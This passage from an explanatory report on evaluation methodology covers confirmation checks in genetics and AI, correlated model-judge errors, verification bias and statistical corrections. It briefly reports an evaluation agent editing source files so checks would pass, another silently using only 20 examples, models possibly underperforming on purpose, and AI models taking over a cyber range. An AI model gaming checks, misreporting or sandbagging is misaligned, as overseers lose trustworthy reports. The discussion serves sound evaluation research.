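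The trial is evidence against assuming that a model which greatly improves a novice's written answers will improve the same person's laboratory work by a similar amount, but neither result shows that the written benchmarks were marked wrongly. The trial's evidence applies only to the models of summer 2025. Models have become much stronger since, people have had more practice using them, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case.

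### A certain proof and an uncertain contribution

In mathematics, a check on the output can be almost free of error. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. He had found the proof with Anthropic's model Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

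A checker can only confirm that a proof establishes the statement in the file, so someone has to make sure the statement is the right one. In this case, other people had already written it. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) reported a formal version of the Riemann Hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof. Two separate programs had confirmed that the theorem Alpöge proved was exactly the one in Mathlib.

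Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded the checks as they finished. All 175,187 modules of the proof compiled without an error, and the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Several independently written checkers accepted the full proof. Two of them come with a formal proof, which assumes set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof.

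This check is better than any reference method a genetics laboratory has. It is slower than reading the claim, tests exactly the same thing and has an error rate close to zero. But it does not show how much of the work Claude did unaided, which someone would want to know before predicting what the model can do next. The checkers would accept the same 17 million lines whether Claude had produced every idea alone or Alpöge had supplied them all and used Claude to write them out. Alpöge says he guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line," as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

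More checkers would add nothing on this point, since they would all examine the same file. A full record of the exchanges between Alpöge and the model would be better evidence, as would a second open problem that Claude worked on without a mathematician's guidance.

### An unintended head start

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests whether models can break into computer systems on simulated networks it calls cyber ranges. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) gives results for its hardest range, a well-defended company network whose designers had not deliberately left a way in. GPT-6.2 Astra took control in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra did so in 11, and according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), an unrelated technical fault stopped the twelfth. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, never succeeded.

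The zero-error formula gives lower bounds of 78% and 76% for the two successful models, so luck is not a serious worry, but the set-up is a bigger one. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) explains that AISI had misconfigured part of the network, which let a model reach protected internal systems without first breaking into the outer ones. The models therefore had a better starting position than the designers intended.

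AISI marked every run correctly, because the models did take control. But a success means only that a model can take over this network from a favourable starting point, and the success rate from the intended starting point is unknown. Twelve runs are no better than one for finding that rate, because they all used the same faulty network, just as the niece's two Sanger tests in the *ENG* family used the same primers.

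Some conclusions hold despite the error. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, its failures still show that the two newer models are much better at this kind of work. The models also had to do original security research, which AISI had not seen on its earlier ranges. AISI disclosed other limits that it had chosen or accepted: it had switched off the models' safeguards, and no human defenders were watching the network. These limits narrow what a success means as much as the misconfiguration does, but they don't make the test differ from its description.

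The range also shows how quickly a negative result can go out of date. Until April 2026, no model had completed even AISI's simulation of a small, weakly defended network, but by December two models had completed the hardened one.

### Settling a disagreement

When a benchmark and a slower test disagree, evaluators can start with the individual cases. If a patch passes the benchmark's tests but a maintainer rejects it because it does not fix the problem, the tests were wrong about what they are meant to check. If the maintainer rejects it because the code is untidy, both verdicts can be right. METR's maintainers recorded a reason for each rejection, so an evaluator can separate the two kinds. An estimate of the benchmark's error rate should include only the first kind, because including the second would make the tests look far less accurate than they are.

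Glasziou and colleagues' idea of a fair umpire applies directly when two verdicts on the same question disagree. Suppose a patch passes the tests but a maintainer says it does not work. A programmer who knows neither verdict could write new tests from the problem description alone and run them on the patch. If a model's score is in doubt because it may have memorised the answers, the umpire is a new set of questions that people find as hard as the old ones.

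When the two tests measure different things, the evaluators can change one condition at a time until the results agree. In the programming study, they could pass the maintainers' comments back to the model and let it revise. If the maintainers then accepted most of the rejected patches, the gap came mainly from allowing only one attempt. In biology, a group of novices and a group of trained scientists could each answer the written questions and do the laboratory work with the same model. If AI helped the scientists in the laboratory but not the novices, the obstacle would be the user's knowledge. If it helped both groups with the written questions but neither in the laboratory, the obstacle would be the practical work. AISI's case needs the least effort, since AISI can correct the network and run the models again.

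The slower test cannot settle an argument if the original claim was vague. If a developer reports that a model passed the tests on 80% of the tasks, maintainers cannot refute that claim by rejecting the model's patches. If the developer instead claims that projects would accept 80% of the patches, a few hundred reviews could show that the claim is false. The developer should therefore state, before the slower test begins, which claim the score is meant to support and what acceptance rate would count against it.

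## Whether the check is independent of what it checks

A slower test can address the right claim and still repeat the screen's mistakes. For confirmation, two methods are independent if their errors do not tend to fall on the same cases. Their correct answers will agree anyway, because both depend on the truth, so we have to compare their errors to tell whether one method is a check on the other.

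Suppose a screen reports 1,000 hits, of which 10 are false, and a second method re-tests them all without rejecting any real ones.

| | Checker passes 2% of false hits | Checker passes 40% of false hits |
|---|---|---|
| False hits left, on average | 0.2 | 4 |
| Chance that at least one is left | 18% | 99% |
| Share of confirmed hits that are false | 0.02% | 0.4% |

Both columns could describe checkers with the same published accuracy. Each might wrongly accept 20 of 1,000 ordinary negative cases, or 2%. An independent checker would also accept about 2% of the screen's false hits. But something about those ten hits caused the screen to fail, and if it also affects the checker, the checker may accept four of them. A laboratory therefore needs to know the checker's error rate on the screen's own errors, which a general accuracy figure does not provide.

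### Two callers and two machines

A laboratory can check a variant cheaply by running a second variant caller on the same reads. Kopernik and colleagues tried this with DeepVariant on the 21 calls that fell below their quality threshold. Sanger had confirmed 16 of these and refuted five. DeepVariant repeated two of the five false calls and missed five of the 16 real ones. If the laboratory had used DeepVariant instead of Sanger, it would have accepted 13 calls, 11 of them real (85%, up from 76% before the check), and discarded eight, five of them real. Because the sample has only five false calls, the true rate at which DeepVariant repeats false calls could be anywhere from about 5% to 85%.

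The same program repeated none of the false calls in Podvalnyi's pseudogene study, so a checker can evidently be independent of the screen for one source of error but not another. New software may handle misplaced reads better, but it cannot correct an error that arose before it ran.

Chennagiri, White and colleagues (2016), in *Orthogonal NGS for High Throughput Clinical Diagnostics*, changed the laboratory work as well. Their company, Claritas Genomics, sequenced each exome twice. In one process, probes captured the DNA and an Illumina machine read it using coloured dyes. In the other, PCR primers selected the DNA and an Ion Proton machine detected the small change in acidity when a base joins the strand. On a Genome in a Bottle sample, the two processes gave identical calls for nearly 95% of the variants.

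Across three repeats, the two machines made 49,167 matching calls, and only one was wrong (it identified the right variant but the wrong number of gene copies carrying it). Allowing for chance, the error rate is probably below one in 10,000. Three other matching calls disagreed with the published reference, but Sanger sequencing supported the calls, and the consortium later removed those entries. Calls made only by the Illumina machine were real about 95% of the time, so they still needed a check.

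An independent check can be fast, as both of these machines are. A second exome cost Claritas about as much as 25 to 50 Sanger reactions and confirmed about 16,000 variants at once. However, the team could measure accuracy at only 28.2 million of the 37.6 million bases it wanted to cover, because the reference had no answers for the rest. The unmeasured bases probably include many of the repetitive stretches where short reads from both machines could align to the same wrong place.

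Sanger is less independent of NGS than its chemistry suggests, because the two tests often share a DNA extract and usually both involve PCR. Chennagiri and colleagues found that some G-to-A changes in stretches very rich in G and C made PCR copy one allele less efficiently in both Sanger and NGS. In their reference sample, taking the Sanger results for three variants at face value could have caused two errors. The Illumina process may be a better check than Sanger for PCR faults in the Proton process, because the Proton process and Sanger both select DNA with primers.

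### One model writes the label and another scores it

Interpretability researchers often use a language model as the checker. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure for sparse-autoencoder features. One model reads passages in which a feature is active and writes a label, such as "French cities". A second model, the scorer, uses the label to predict where the feature is active in new passages. In a version called fuzzing, some words are marked and the scorer decides whether they fit the label. The label's score depends on how well the predictions match the recorded activations.

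The recorded activations are a safeguard, because the scorer cannot just rate a label as good. But the two models may have learned from much of the same text, and sometimes they are the same model. If both use "formal language" to mean legal contracts, that label would score well on a feature for contracts but mislead a person who read it in the ordinary sense. A high score shows that one model can pass information to another, but it doesn't quite show that the label is right.

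*DECODE* (2026), a system for diagnosing bad labels, uses the same model as writer and scorer. The paper accepts that the model might favour its own work, but argues that yes-or-no classification limits the problem. That is a reasonable answer to favouritism, but it does not address a misunderstanding that the writer and scorer share.

Swapping which model writes the labels and which tests them is an easy precaution, and it shows how much a result depends on that choice. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026), a Qwen model and a Mistral model each wrote labels and tested the other's. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Qwen's labels for the 100 most important features of a GPT-2 autoencoder scored 0.47 with Mistral as the tester, while Mistral's labels for the same features scored 0.67 with Qwen as the tester. For random features the two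 scores were much closer, at 0.75 and 0.71.

A scorer can also do well for reasons unrelated to the label. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia, a public database of features. Passages where a GPT-2 feature was active had 1.9 marked tokens on average, and the others had 3.6. A rule that only counted the marks, given how many the inactive passages had, reached an accuracy of 0.969, while the language models that read the labels reached 0.838. A score is poor evidence for a label if a rule that never reads the label can beat it. However, Chen found no sign that the models were counting marks, and did not show that published rankings of features were wrong.

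*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) found a related problem with models that use an explanation to predict another system's output. Three of the four models it tested did about as well without the explanation, presumably because they could work out the likely output themselves.

### Judges that make the same mistakes

Several teams have measured how often language models make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. When one model marks another's work, a judge that makes the same mistake as the model it is marking will mark the wrong answer correct.

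Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven developers whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For every pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, φ, which is 0 for independent judges and 1 for judges that always fail together. If the average correlation is φ̄, then *k* judges are worth about

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1) φ̄)

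independent votes. With nine judges and an average of 0.391, that is 2.18 votes. Adding more judges of the same sort could never raise it above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time.

The correct answers in this test were the majority views of 100 people, and many of the sentences were ambiguous, so some of the shared "errors" may have been sensible minority readings. But ambiguity can't fully explain them, because the same judges were worth 2.0 votes on another task, where the answers were definite.

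Using models from different companies made little difference. The average correlation was about 0.44 for models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones, and the highest, 0.60, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Those models date from 2025, but newer ones may not be more independent, since Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models made more similar errors, even when their developers and designs differed.

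Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, came closest to the two-machine experiment in genetics. They compared ordinary language models with Jev, a model that only gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers. The language models repeated 96% of Jev's most confident errors, although Rao and Callison-Burch had expected the difference in design to lead to different mistakes.

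| Shared error | Observed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|
| Two models that are both wrong give the same answer (Kim and colleagues) | 60% | 33% |
| Nine judges agree and are wrong (Kohli) | 9.1% | about 0.02% |
| Language models repeat Jev's most confident errors (Rao and Callison-Burch) | 96.0% | 50.3% |

Some of the errors in the last row may belong to the human raters, whose labels counted as correct. Rao and Callison-Burch note that the raters may have followed conventions missing from the instructions. Even so, judges that were different types of model usually made the same mistake, whereas Claritas's two machines, which used different chemistry, rarely did.

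A judge may also favour answers from its own model family, even if its other errors are independent. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, had four families of open models judge one another's answers. Qwen's answers were the best, so a Qwen judge could prefer them without favouritism. The team therefore compared how much support the same answers got from the Qwen judge and from the others. All four families' answers got more support from a judge in their own family, by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

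*CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark, found a modest leniency of this kind among newer judges, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. But in *Play Favorites* (2025), some older Claude models showed almost no preference for their own answers, and Llama 3 8B marked its own down. Evaluators can avoid favouritism by choosing a judge from an unrelated family, but Kohli's results suggest that this will do little about shared errors.

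The type of question may matter more than the choice of judge. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, compared five models with human raters on answers in eight Indian languages. The models agreed with people 88% as well as people agreed with one another on whether an answer met checkable requirements, but only 58% as well on whether its language was acceptable. On the language question, the models still agreed with each other as closely as the people did, so someone who looked only at the models' agreement would have missed the problem. Judging broad feature labels, such as "deception", is probably more like judging language than checking requirements.

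### Running it again and testing it another way

Repeating an analysis is an even weaker form of independence, but published work often fails that test too. In *The Story is Not the Science* (February 2026), Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues reran 30 pieces of interpretability research, 20 produced by AI agents and 10 by people. An evaluation agent built on Claude Code ran the code, tried to reproduce the results and checked whether they supported the conclusions.

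More than 90% of the projects had at least one reproducibility failure, and 80% had at least one failure of coherence, such as a missing significance test. These rates are high partly because a single failed checklist item counted as a failure, and an item failed if any of three runs failed it. Many of the problems were missing packages or mismatched array sizes, which do not make a conclusion false. Others were more serious. One agent reported strong support for a circuit whose measured performance was −4.2%. In another project, a correlation reported as 0.66 came out at 0.72, because the original agent had used only the first 20 examples without saying so.

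Three of the researchers also checked the projects by hand. The evaluation agent caught 67 of the 87 problems they found and reported 51 more. But its three runs all used the same system, so all three could miss the same problem. In early trials, the agent sometimes edited the source files so that a check would pass, and the team had to restrict its access.

A successful re-run shows that the code produces the reported number, but not that the prompts were well chosen or that the number measures the right thing, since the re-run uses the same prompts and measure. The evaluation agent therefore also tested whether findings held for new models and new data.

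Wang, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanist*, build this distinction into a system that does interpretability research by itself. One agent first confirms that the reported results come from completed experiments. If they support the conclusion, it then tests whether the conclusion survives a change of method, data or model. In the system's four case studies, however, the agents that proposed, ran and verified the experiments all used Claude Opus 4.7. The experiments varied, but the same model decided which variations would be a fair test. (A different model, GPT-5.4, reviewed the findings that failed verification.)

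A repeat is more informative when it fails. Delisle and Tan trained autoencoders on GPT-2 several times, changing only the random starting point. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features in one run had no close match in another, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random. The team traced this to a single dominant direction in the model's activations, which each autoencoder had rebuilt from a different set of features. When they removed that direction before training, 73 to 99.5% of the top features recurred in the affected models. The failed repeats therefore exposed a real flaw. The later agreement shows that the top features no longer depend much on the starting point, but not that anyone has labelled them correctly.

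### When agreement is evidence

Philosophers of science call agreement between independent methods robustness. William Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, argued that we have good reason to treat a thing as real if we can detect it in several independent ways, because the methods are unlikely to all fail in the same direction. He also warned that robustness can be an illusion. Biologists had built many mathematical models of group selection, in which evolution favours traits that help a whole group. Group selection had little effect in most of these models, but they shared simplifying assumptions that made the effect small.

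In *Objectivity in Experimental Inquiry*, Sylvia Culp (1995) responded to the sceptical argument that scientists trust a technique because it gives correct results, but often know which results are correct only by using that technique. She appealed to robustness, the agreement between techniques that rest on different theories, and used DNA sequencing as one example. Sanger's method copies a strand, whereas the older Maxam–Gilbert method uses chemicals to cut an existing one. If both give the same sequence, the agreement is unlikely to result from a mistake in the theory behind one of them.

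Robert Hudson (2014) disagrees in *Seeing Things*. He examines historical cases such as the mesosome, a structure that biologists saw in bacteria under the electron microscope and later judged to be an artifact of sample preparation. On Hudson's account, they settled the matter by working out which preparation methods were reliable, and the number of methods that agreed mattered little. If one method is known to be reliable, a worse one seems to add nothing.

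A poorer method can still add to a reliable check if the two make independent errors. Suppose that one in 100 findings is still false after the reliable check, and that the poorer method accepts 90% of real findings and 30% of false ones. If the errors are independent, about one in 300 findings that pass both will be false. But if the two methods tend to make the same errors, and the poorer one accepts 90% of the false findings that survived the first check, the share stays at one in 100, so the second check doesn't help. Hudson's advice is therefore sound whenever nobody knows how independent the poorer method is.

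Hudson does see value in a second test that targets a specific doubt about the first. In *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning*, Jonah Schupbach (2018) gives a similar account of robustness, in which a new method adds support if it can rule out an explanation that the earlier results left open. By this standard, the Florence laboratory's new primers were a good check despite using the same chemistry, because they could rule out a fault at the old primer sites, but they would have been a poor check for a sample swap.

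Jacob Stegenga (2009), in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance*, raises a separate problem, which is that methods often disagree and there is no accepted rule for combining their results. Studies of how influenza spreads, for instance, have supported different conclusions. Geneticists can often trace the cause of a disagreement, as Beck's team did, but that is harder when the methods measure different things.

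Stegenga and Tarun Menon (2017) later argued in *Robustness and Independent Evidence* that methods can differ in their materials and assumptions and still fail to give independent evidence. Jev and the language models, for example, differ in design, but only a count of their errors could show whether they fail on the same cases.

### Measuring independence with planted errors

Evaluators can make such a count by giving both methods findings already known to be false. Chen did a simple version of this by shuffling labels among features. Jev's predictions had an average correlation with the true activations of 0.331 with the real labels and 0.013 with the shuffled ones, so its score depended on the label. But a shuffled label is usually an easy error to catch. A labelling model is more likely to mislabel a feature that responds to all European places as "French cities" than as "semicolons".

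Suppose researchers write 400 plausible but wrong labels for features whose functions they already know, then run both the screen and the checker on every label.

| | Checker accepts | Checker rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Screen accepts** | 40 | 60 |
| **Screen rejects** | 6 | 294 |

The checker accepts 46 of the 400 wrong labels, or 11.5%. If its errors were independent of the screen's, it would accept 11 or 12 of the 100 wrong labels that got past the screen. It accepts 40, so in use it would miss wrong labels at more than three times its overall rate. The test also needs some correct labels, because without them a checker that rejected everything would look perfect.

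If the researchers care only about errors that get past the screen, they can plant only those. If they plant 50 and the checker accepts none, the zero-error formula gives an upper limit of about 6% for the checker's error rate. That would rule out a rate of 40% but would not show that the rate is as low as 2%.

Planted errors should resemble the ones the screen makes. For research code, someone could secretly limit a working project's evaluation to the first 20 examples, as the agent in Bai's study did, then see whether the reviewers notice. Each type of error needs its own test. A laboratory that tested DeepVariant only on pseudogene errors might find that it repeated none of them, and would have no warning of false calls like the two DeepVariant repeated in Moscow.

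## What checking only the positive results leaves unknown

Even a fully independent check can correct only the results it is applied to. Genetics laboratories and AI researchers mostly check what a screen has flagged, so they can estimate what share of the flagged results are real (the screen's PPV) but not what share of the real cases it flags (its sensitivity).

Suppose a screen flags 100 of 10,000 candidates, and a reliable check confirms 95 of those 100. The PPV is 95%, but the sensitivity is 100% if none of the 9,900 unflagged candidates is real and less than 10% if 900 of them are.

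The researchers could also check some of the unflagged candidates. Say they pick 300 at random and none is real. By the zero-error formula, up to 1% of the unflagged candidates could still be real, which would mean 99 misses and a sensitivity of 95 / (95 + 99), or 49%. To show a sensitivity of at least 90%, they would need to check about 2,800 unflagged candidates without finding a real one, which is 28 times as many checks as they needed for the hits.

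A screen that ranks its candidates makes this easier, since the misses are probably concentrated just below the cut-off. The researchers could check most of the next few hundred candidates and a thin random sample of the rest, as long as they weight each result by how likely they were to pick it. (The random-subset test for AtP\* is cheaper still, but it needs candidates that can be tested many at a time.)

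### Verification bias

Medical researchers face this problem whenever the reference test is a biopsy or something equally unpleasant, because few patients with a normal screening result will have the test. If researchers calculate accuracy from only the patients who had it, their estimate is subject to verification bias. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction for this bias in 1983.

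Cronin and Vickers (2008) give an example with 500 patients who have a scan for cancer.

| Scan | Patients | Biopsied | Cancers found | Cancers expected if all had a biopsy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among the biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, a sensitivity of 91%. The last column applies the Begg–Greenes correction, which assumes that patients without a biopsy have cancer at the same rate as biopsied patients with the same scan result. Under that assumption, the scan catches 67 of 117 cancers, or 57%.

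The PPV is 67% with or without the correction. De Groot, Bossuyt and colleagues (2011) explain in *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* that predictive values stay unbiased if the decision to verify depends only on the test result. If it also depends on other information, predictive values can also be biased. For example, if an interpretability researcher follows up only the flagged features with plausible labels, the measured PPV may not hold for the other flagged features.

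When the check finds few misses, a single case can change the corrected sensitivity a lot. If the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found one cancer instead of five, the corrected sensitivity would be 87%, and if they had found none, it would be 100%. Cronin and Vickers cite a 2004 study by Dannecker and colleagues of a self-collected swab test for cervical cancer. Only 122 of its 435 participants had the reference examination, none of the negative results checked was wrong, and the corrected sensitivity was 100%. A single missed case would have lowered it to 70%. A good screening test misses few cases, so its sensitivity is especially hard to measure this way.

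Checking the negatives with a less accurate method creates a different bias. De Groot and colleagues describe a study of a test for elbow fractures that planned X-rays for patients who tested positive and a telephone call after 7 to 10 days for those who tested negative. A telephone call can miss a small fracture that an X-ray would show. Of the patients who tested negative, 181 had X-rays anyway, and a correction based on them brought the test's negative predictive value below the 97% the researchers wanted. AI evaluators would make the same mistake if they had experts check the flagged transcripts and used a small model to check the rest, then combined the results as if both checks were equally accurate.

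### Re-testing only the disagreements

Researchers often compare a new test with an older, imperfect one and use a third test only on the cases where the two disagree. This makes the new test look better than it is. Hadgu (1996), in *The discrepancy in discrepant analysis*, warned about the practice in studies of DNA tests for chlamydia and pointed out that the bias remains even if the third test is perfect.

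The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also advises against it. An example in its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) has 220 people, 51 of whom have the disease:

| New test | Older test | People | With the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | 40 | 39 |
| Positive | Negative | 5 | 5 |
| Negative | Positive | 4 | 1 |
| Negative | Negative | 171 | 6 |

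The new test finds 44 of the 51 cases, a sensitivity of 86%. If the researchers use a perfect reference test on only the nine people in the middle rows, and assume that the two tests are right wherever they agree, they will count 46 cases, of which the new test found 45, and report a sensitivity of 98%. Their calculation leaves out the six people whose disease both tests missed.

Re-testing only the disagreements can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse, so even settling them by coin toss would raise the apparent agreement. Developers have continued to publish agreement figures revised in this way. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel* reports that positive agreement "improved to 95.3%" after further testing of 62 disagreements.

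Beck and colleagues similarly re-tested only the 19 disagreements between NGS and Sanger, and reported 99.965% agreement, up from 99.66% before the re-test. Under the FDA guidance, the higher figure would not count as a measure of accuracy. The guidance also states that repeating one of the original tests to settle a disagreement provides no useful information, which seems too strict when a second Sanger run contradicts the first. The conclusion that Sanger caused most of the disagreements still stands.

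The two methods probably rarely made the same error. The two machines at Claritas Genomics agreed on only one wrong call in 49,167. At that rate, the 5,641 calls on which Beck's two methods agreed would contain less than one error. But that rate comes from regions where the reference sequence is reliable, and checking a modest sample of Beck's own agreements would not have settled the question. If a third method had confirmed every call in a sample of 300, there could still have been 56 shared errors among the 5,641, far more than the two the team counted.

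Variants that NGS missed were not counted either, although ClinSeq had Sanger data that might have revealed some of them. Sanger supported 583 calls with quality scores below 10, which were in the study only because another participant had a better call at the same position. A laboratory that discarded every call below 10 would have lost about a tenth of the real variants, yet its PPV would have been slightly higher.

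Audits of AI benchmarks are often one-sided in the same way. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified and much of Ansari's physics review covered only questions that a model had trouble with, so the corrections will mostly raise scores. To find wrong answers that were marked right, the reviewers would also have to check a random sample of the successes. The FDA similarly recommends re-testing some of the results on which two tests agree.

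### Abilities that the test did not bring out

A patient's DNA has the same sequence however the laboratory examines it, so another method could still find a variant that NGS missed. Testing a model for a dangerous ability is harder because the model's performance depends on what evaluators ask and how they ask it. A low score may mean the model lacks the ability or that the test failed to bring it out.

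| Why a capable model might fail | What evaluators can try |
|---|---|
| It misunderstands the task or the answer format | Reworded prompts and worked examples |
| It needs tools or more time | Web search, code execution, a larger budget |
| It succeeds only occasionally | Many attempts at each task |
| It refuses, or does badly on purpose | A version without safeguards, fine-tuning on similar tasks |

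A model that solves a task 2% of the time will usually fail a single trial, but it has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. If the user can easily recognise success, as with a program that either breaks into a computer or doesn't, the 87% figure is the better guide to the danger.

Evaluators can fine-tune the model, which means training it further, on correct solutions to some tasks and then test it on others of the same kind. This should make it harder for the model to keep refusing or underperforming, but the training might teach the ability instead of revealing it. If 50 examples raise the score from 2% to 60%, the model probably had most of the ability already, whereas if it takes 50,000, the model may have learned the ability from the examples. Evaluators could give the same training to a weaker model for comparison.

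Evaluators can also measure how well their methods bring out hidden abilities. One team could train a copy of the model to fail at chemistry unless the prompt contains a password, then ask a second team to recover the original score without knowing the password. If the second team recovers only half of the lost score, a low score from its methods is weak evidence that an ordinary model lacks an ability. A full recovery would be encouraging, though an ability that was deliberately locked may be easier to recover than one that a model hides without being trained to.

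A success by any method proves that the model has the ability, but a failure shows only that the methods tried did not work. A developer should therefore report how hard the evaluators tried. Others can test a claim such as "The model solved none of 300 tasks, with 100 attempts at each and fine-tuning on similar tasks." The zero-error formula then puts the success rate on tasks of that kind below 1%. This bound does not cover prompts that nobody tried or dangerous abilities for which nobody wrote a task.

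Missing features are a similar problem in interpretability. Researchers can sample the unflagged features of a sparse autoencoder, but the one they need may not be among them. The autoencoder may never have learned it, or may have split it among several features. Even a feature it did learn will look irrelevant if it is inactive on all the test prompts. To look for a missed deception feature, researchers would need to take prompts on which the model is known to deceive and check whether any combination of features accounts for the behaviour. If none does, the autoencoder has probably missed something.

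### Correcting 10,000 verdicts with 200 human labels

Evaluators who only want an overall rate do not need to know which results are wrong. They can measure an automated judge's errors on a small random sample and use them to correct the rate.

Suppose a language model reads 10,000 transcripts of an AI agent at work and passes the 30% in which it thinks the agent completed its task. People then label a random 200 of the transcripts. The judge passed 64 of these (32%) and the people passed 48 (24%). The judge made 24 mistakes:

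| | Humans pass | Humans fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Judge passes** | 44 | 20 |
| **Judge fails** | 4 | 132 |

If people had labelled only the transcripts that the judge passed, they would have found the 20 false passes but none of the four false fails. Those four were among 136 failed transcripts, and at that rate the judge wrongly failed about 200 of the full 10,000.

One correction comes from a 1978 paper by Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Let θ be the true pass rate, q₁ the judge's sensitivity (44/48, or 91.7%) and q₀ its specificity, the share of true failures that it fails (132/152, or 86.8%). The share that the judge passes is

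p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ).

The first term is the correct passes and the second is the false ones. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

With p = 0.30, the corrected rate is 0.168 / 0.785, or 21.5%.

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues introduced in 2023, is simpler in this case. The judge passed 8 percentage points too many of the labelled transcripts, so the evaluators subtract 8 from 30 and get 22%. The 95% margin of error comes from the variance of the judge's mistakes in the small sample and the variance of its verdicts in the large one:

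1.96 × √(0.1136/200 + 0.21/10,000) = 4.8 points.

With the human labels alone, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.1824/200), or 5.9 percentage points. Adding the judge reduces it because the judge's mistakes vary less from one transcript to the next than the outcomes do. The reduction here is about what 110 extra human labels would give. Judging another million transcripts would reduce it almost no further, since nearly all the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 200 human labels.

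A refinement called PPI++ starts from the human rate and adds only part of the difference between the judge's rates on the two sets:

θ = 0.24 + λ(0.30 − 0.32).

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary PPI, and setting it to 0 ignores the judge. The best value depends on how closely the judge follows the human labels, and in this example it is about 0.66.

| Estimate | Pass rate | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
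| Judge alone | 30% | ±0.9 |
| Human labels alone | 24% | ±5.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 21.5% | ±5.9 |
| PPI | 22% | ±4.8 |
| PPI++ | 22.7% | ±4.2 |

The judge's own figure is almost certainly wrong, even though it has by far the smallest margin of error. That margin reflects only the choice of transcripts and leaves out the judge's mistakes.

Researchers have recently applied both corrections to model judges. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, used the Rogan–Gladen formula on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. With GPT-4.1-mini as the judge and human labels for a tenth of the comparisons, the formula removed most of the bias in the win rates of six models. But none of the seven judges they assessed there, including Claude Opus 4.6, was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than one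 based on the human labels alone. To do that, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% of each, and more if the true rate is far from 50%. GPT-4.1-mini did meet this requirement on AlpacaEval, which was easier for it to judge.

PPI usually gives a smaller margin of error, but Rogan–Gladen works better with old labels. Suppose the 200 labelled transcripts had come from an earlier agent that actually passed half its tasks, and that the judge's sensitivity and specificity were the same as before. The judge would have overcounted that agent's passes by only 2.4 percentage points, because the agent had fewer failures that the judge could mistake for passes. PPI would subtract those 2.4 points from the judge's 30% pass rate for the new agent and give 27.6%. Rogan–Gladen would still give 21.5%, because it uses the two error rates separately.

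That advantage disappears if the judge makes more errors on one model than another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on the biology questions of the MMLU-Pro benchmark. Gemma was actually 4.8 points better. With Mistral Large as the judge and one set of error rates applied to both models, the Rogan–Gladen estimate put Gemma 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). The uncorrected verdicts put it 13 points behind, so the correction made the error worse.

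The reason is the formula's denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. Dividing by it enlarges any error in the numerator. In the example with 10,000 transcripts the denominator was 0.785, so an error of one point became 1.3 points. For Gemma's biology answers it was only about 0.09, which would turn one point into 11. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, with an interval that excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, and weakening the claim when they are poor. Every version of the correction also treats the human labels as correct, so it cannot remove mistakes in those labels.

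### Hits that arise by chance

When researchers test thousands of features, many will seem related to a behaviour by chance. Suppose they test the 32,768 features of one sparse autoencoder for a link with positive or negative film reviews, and accept any feature whose result would arise by chance less than 5% of the time. If 100 features have a real link and all of them pass, about 1,630 others will also pass, and 94% of the accepted features will be false positives.

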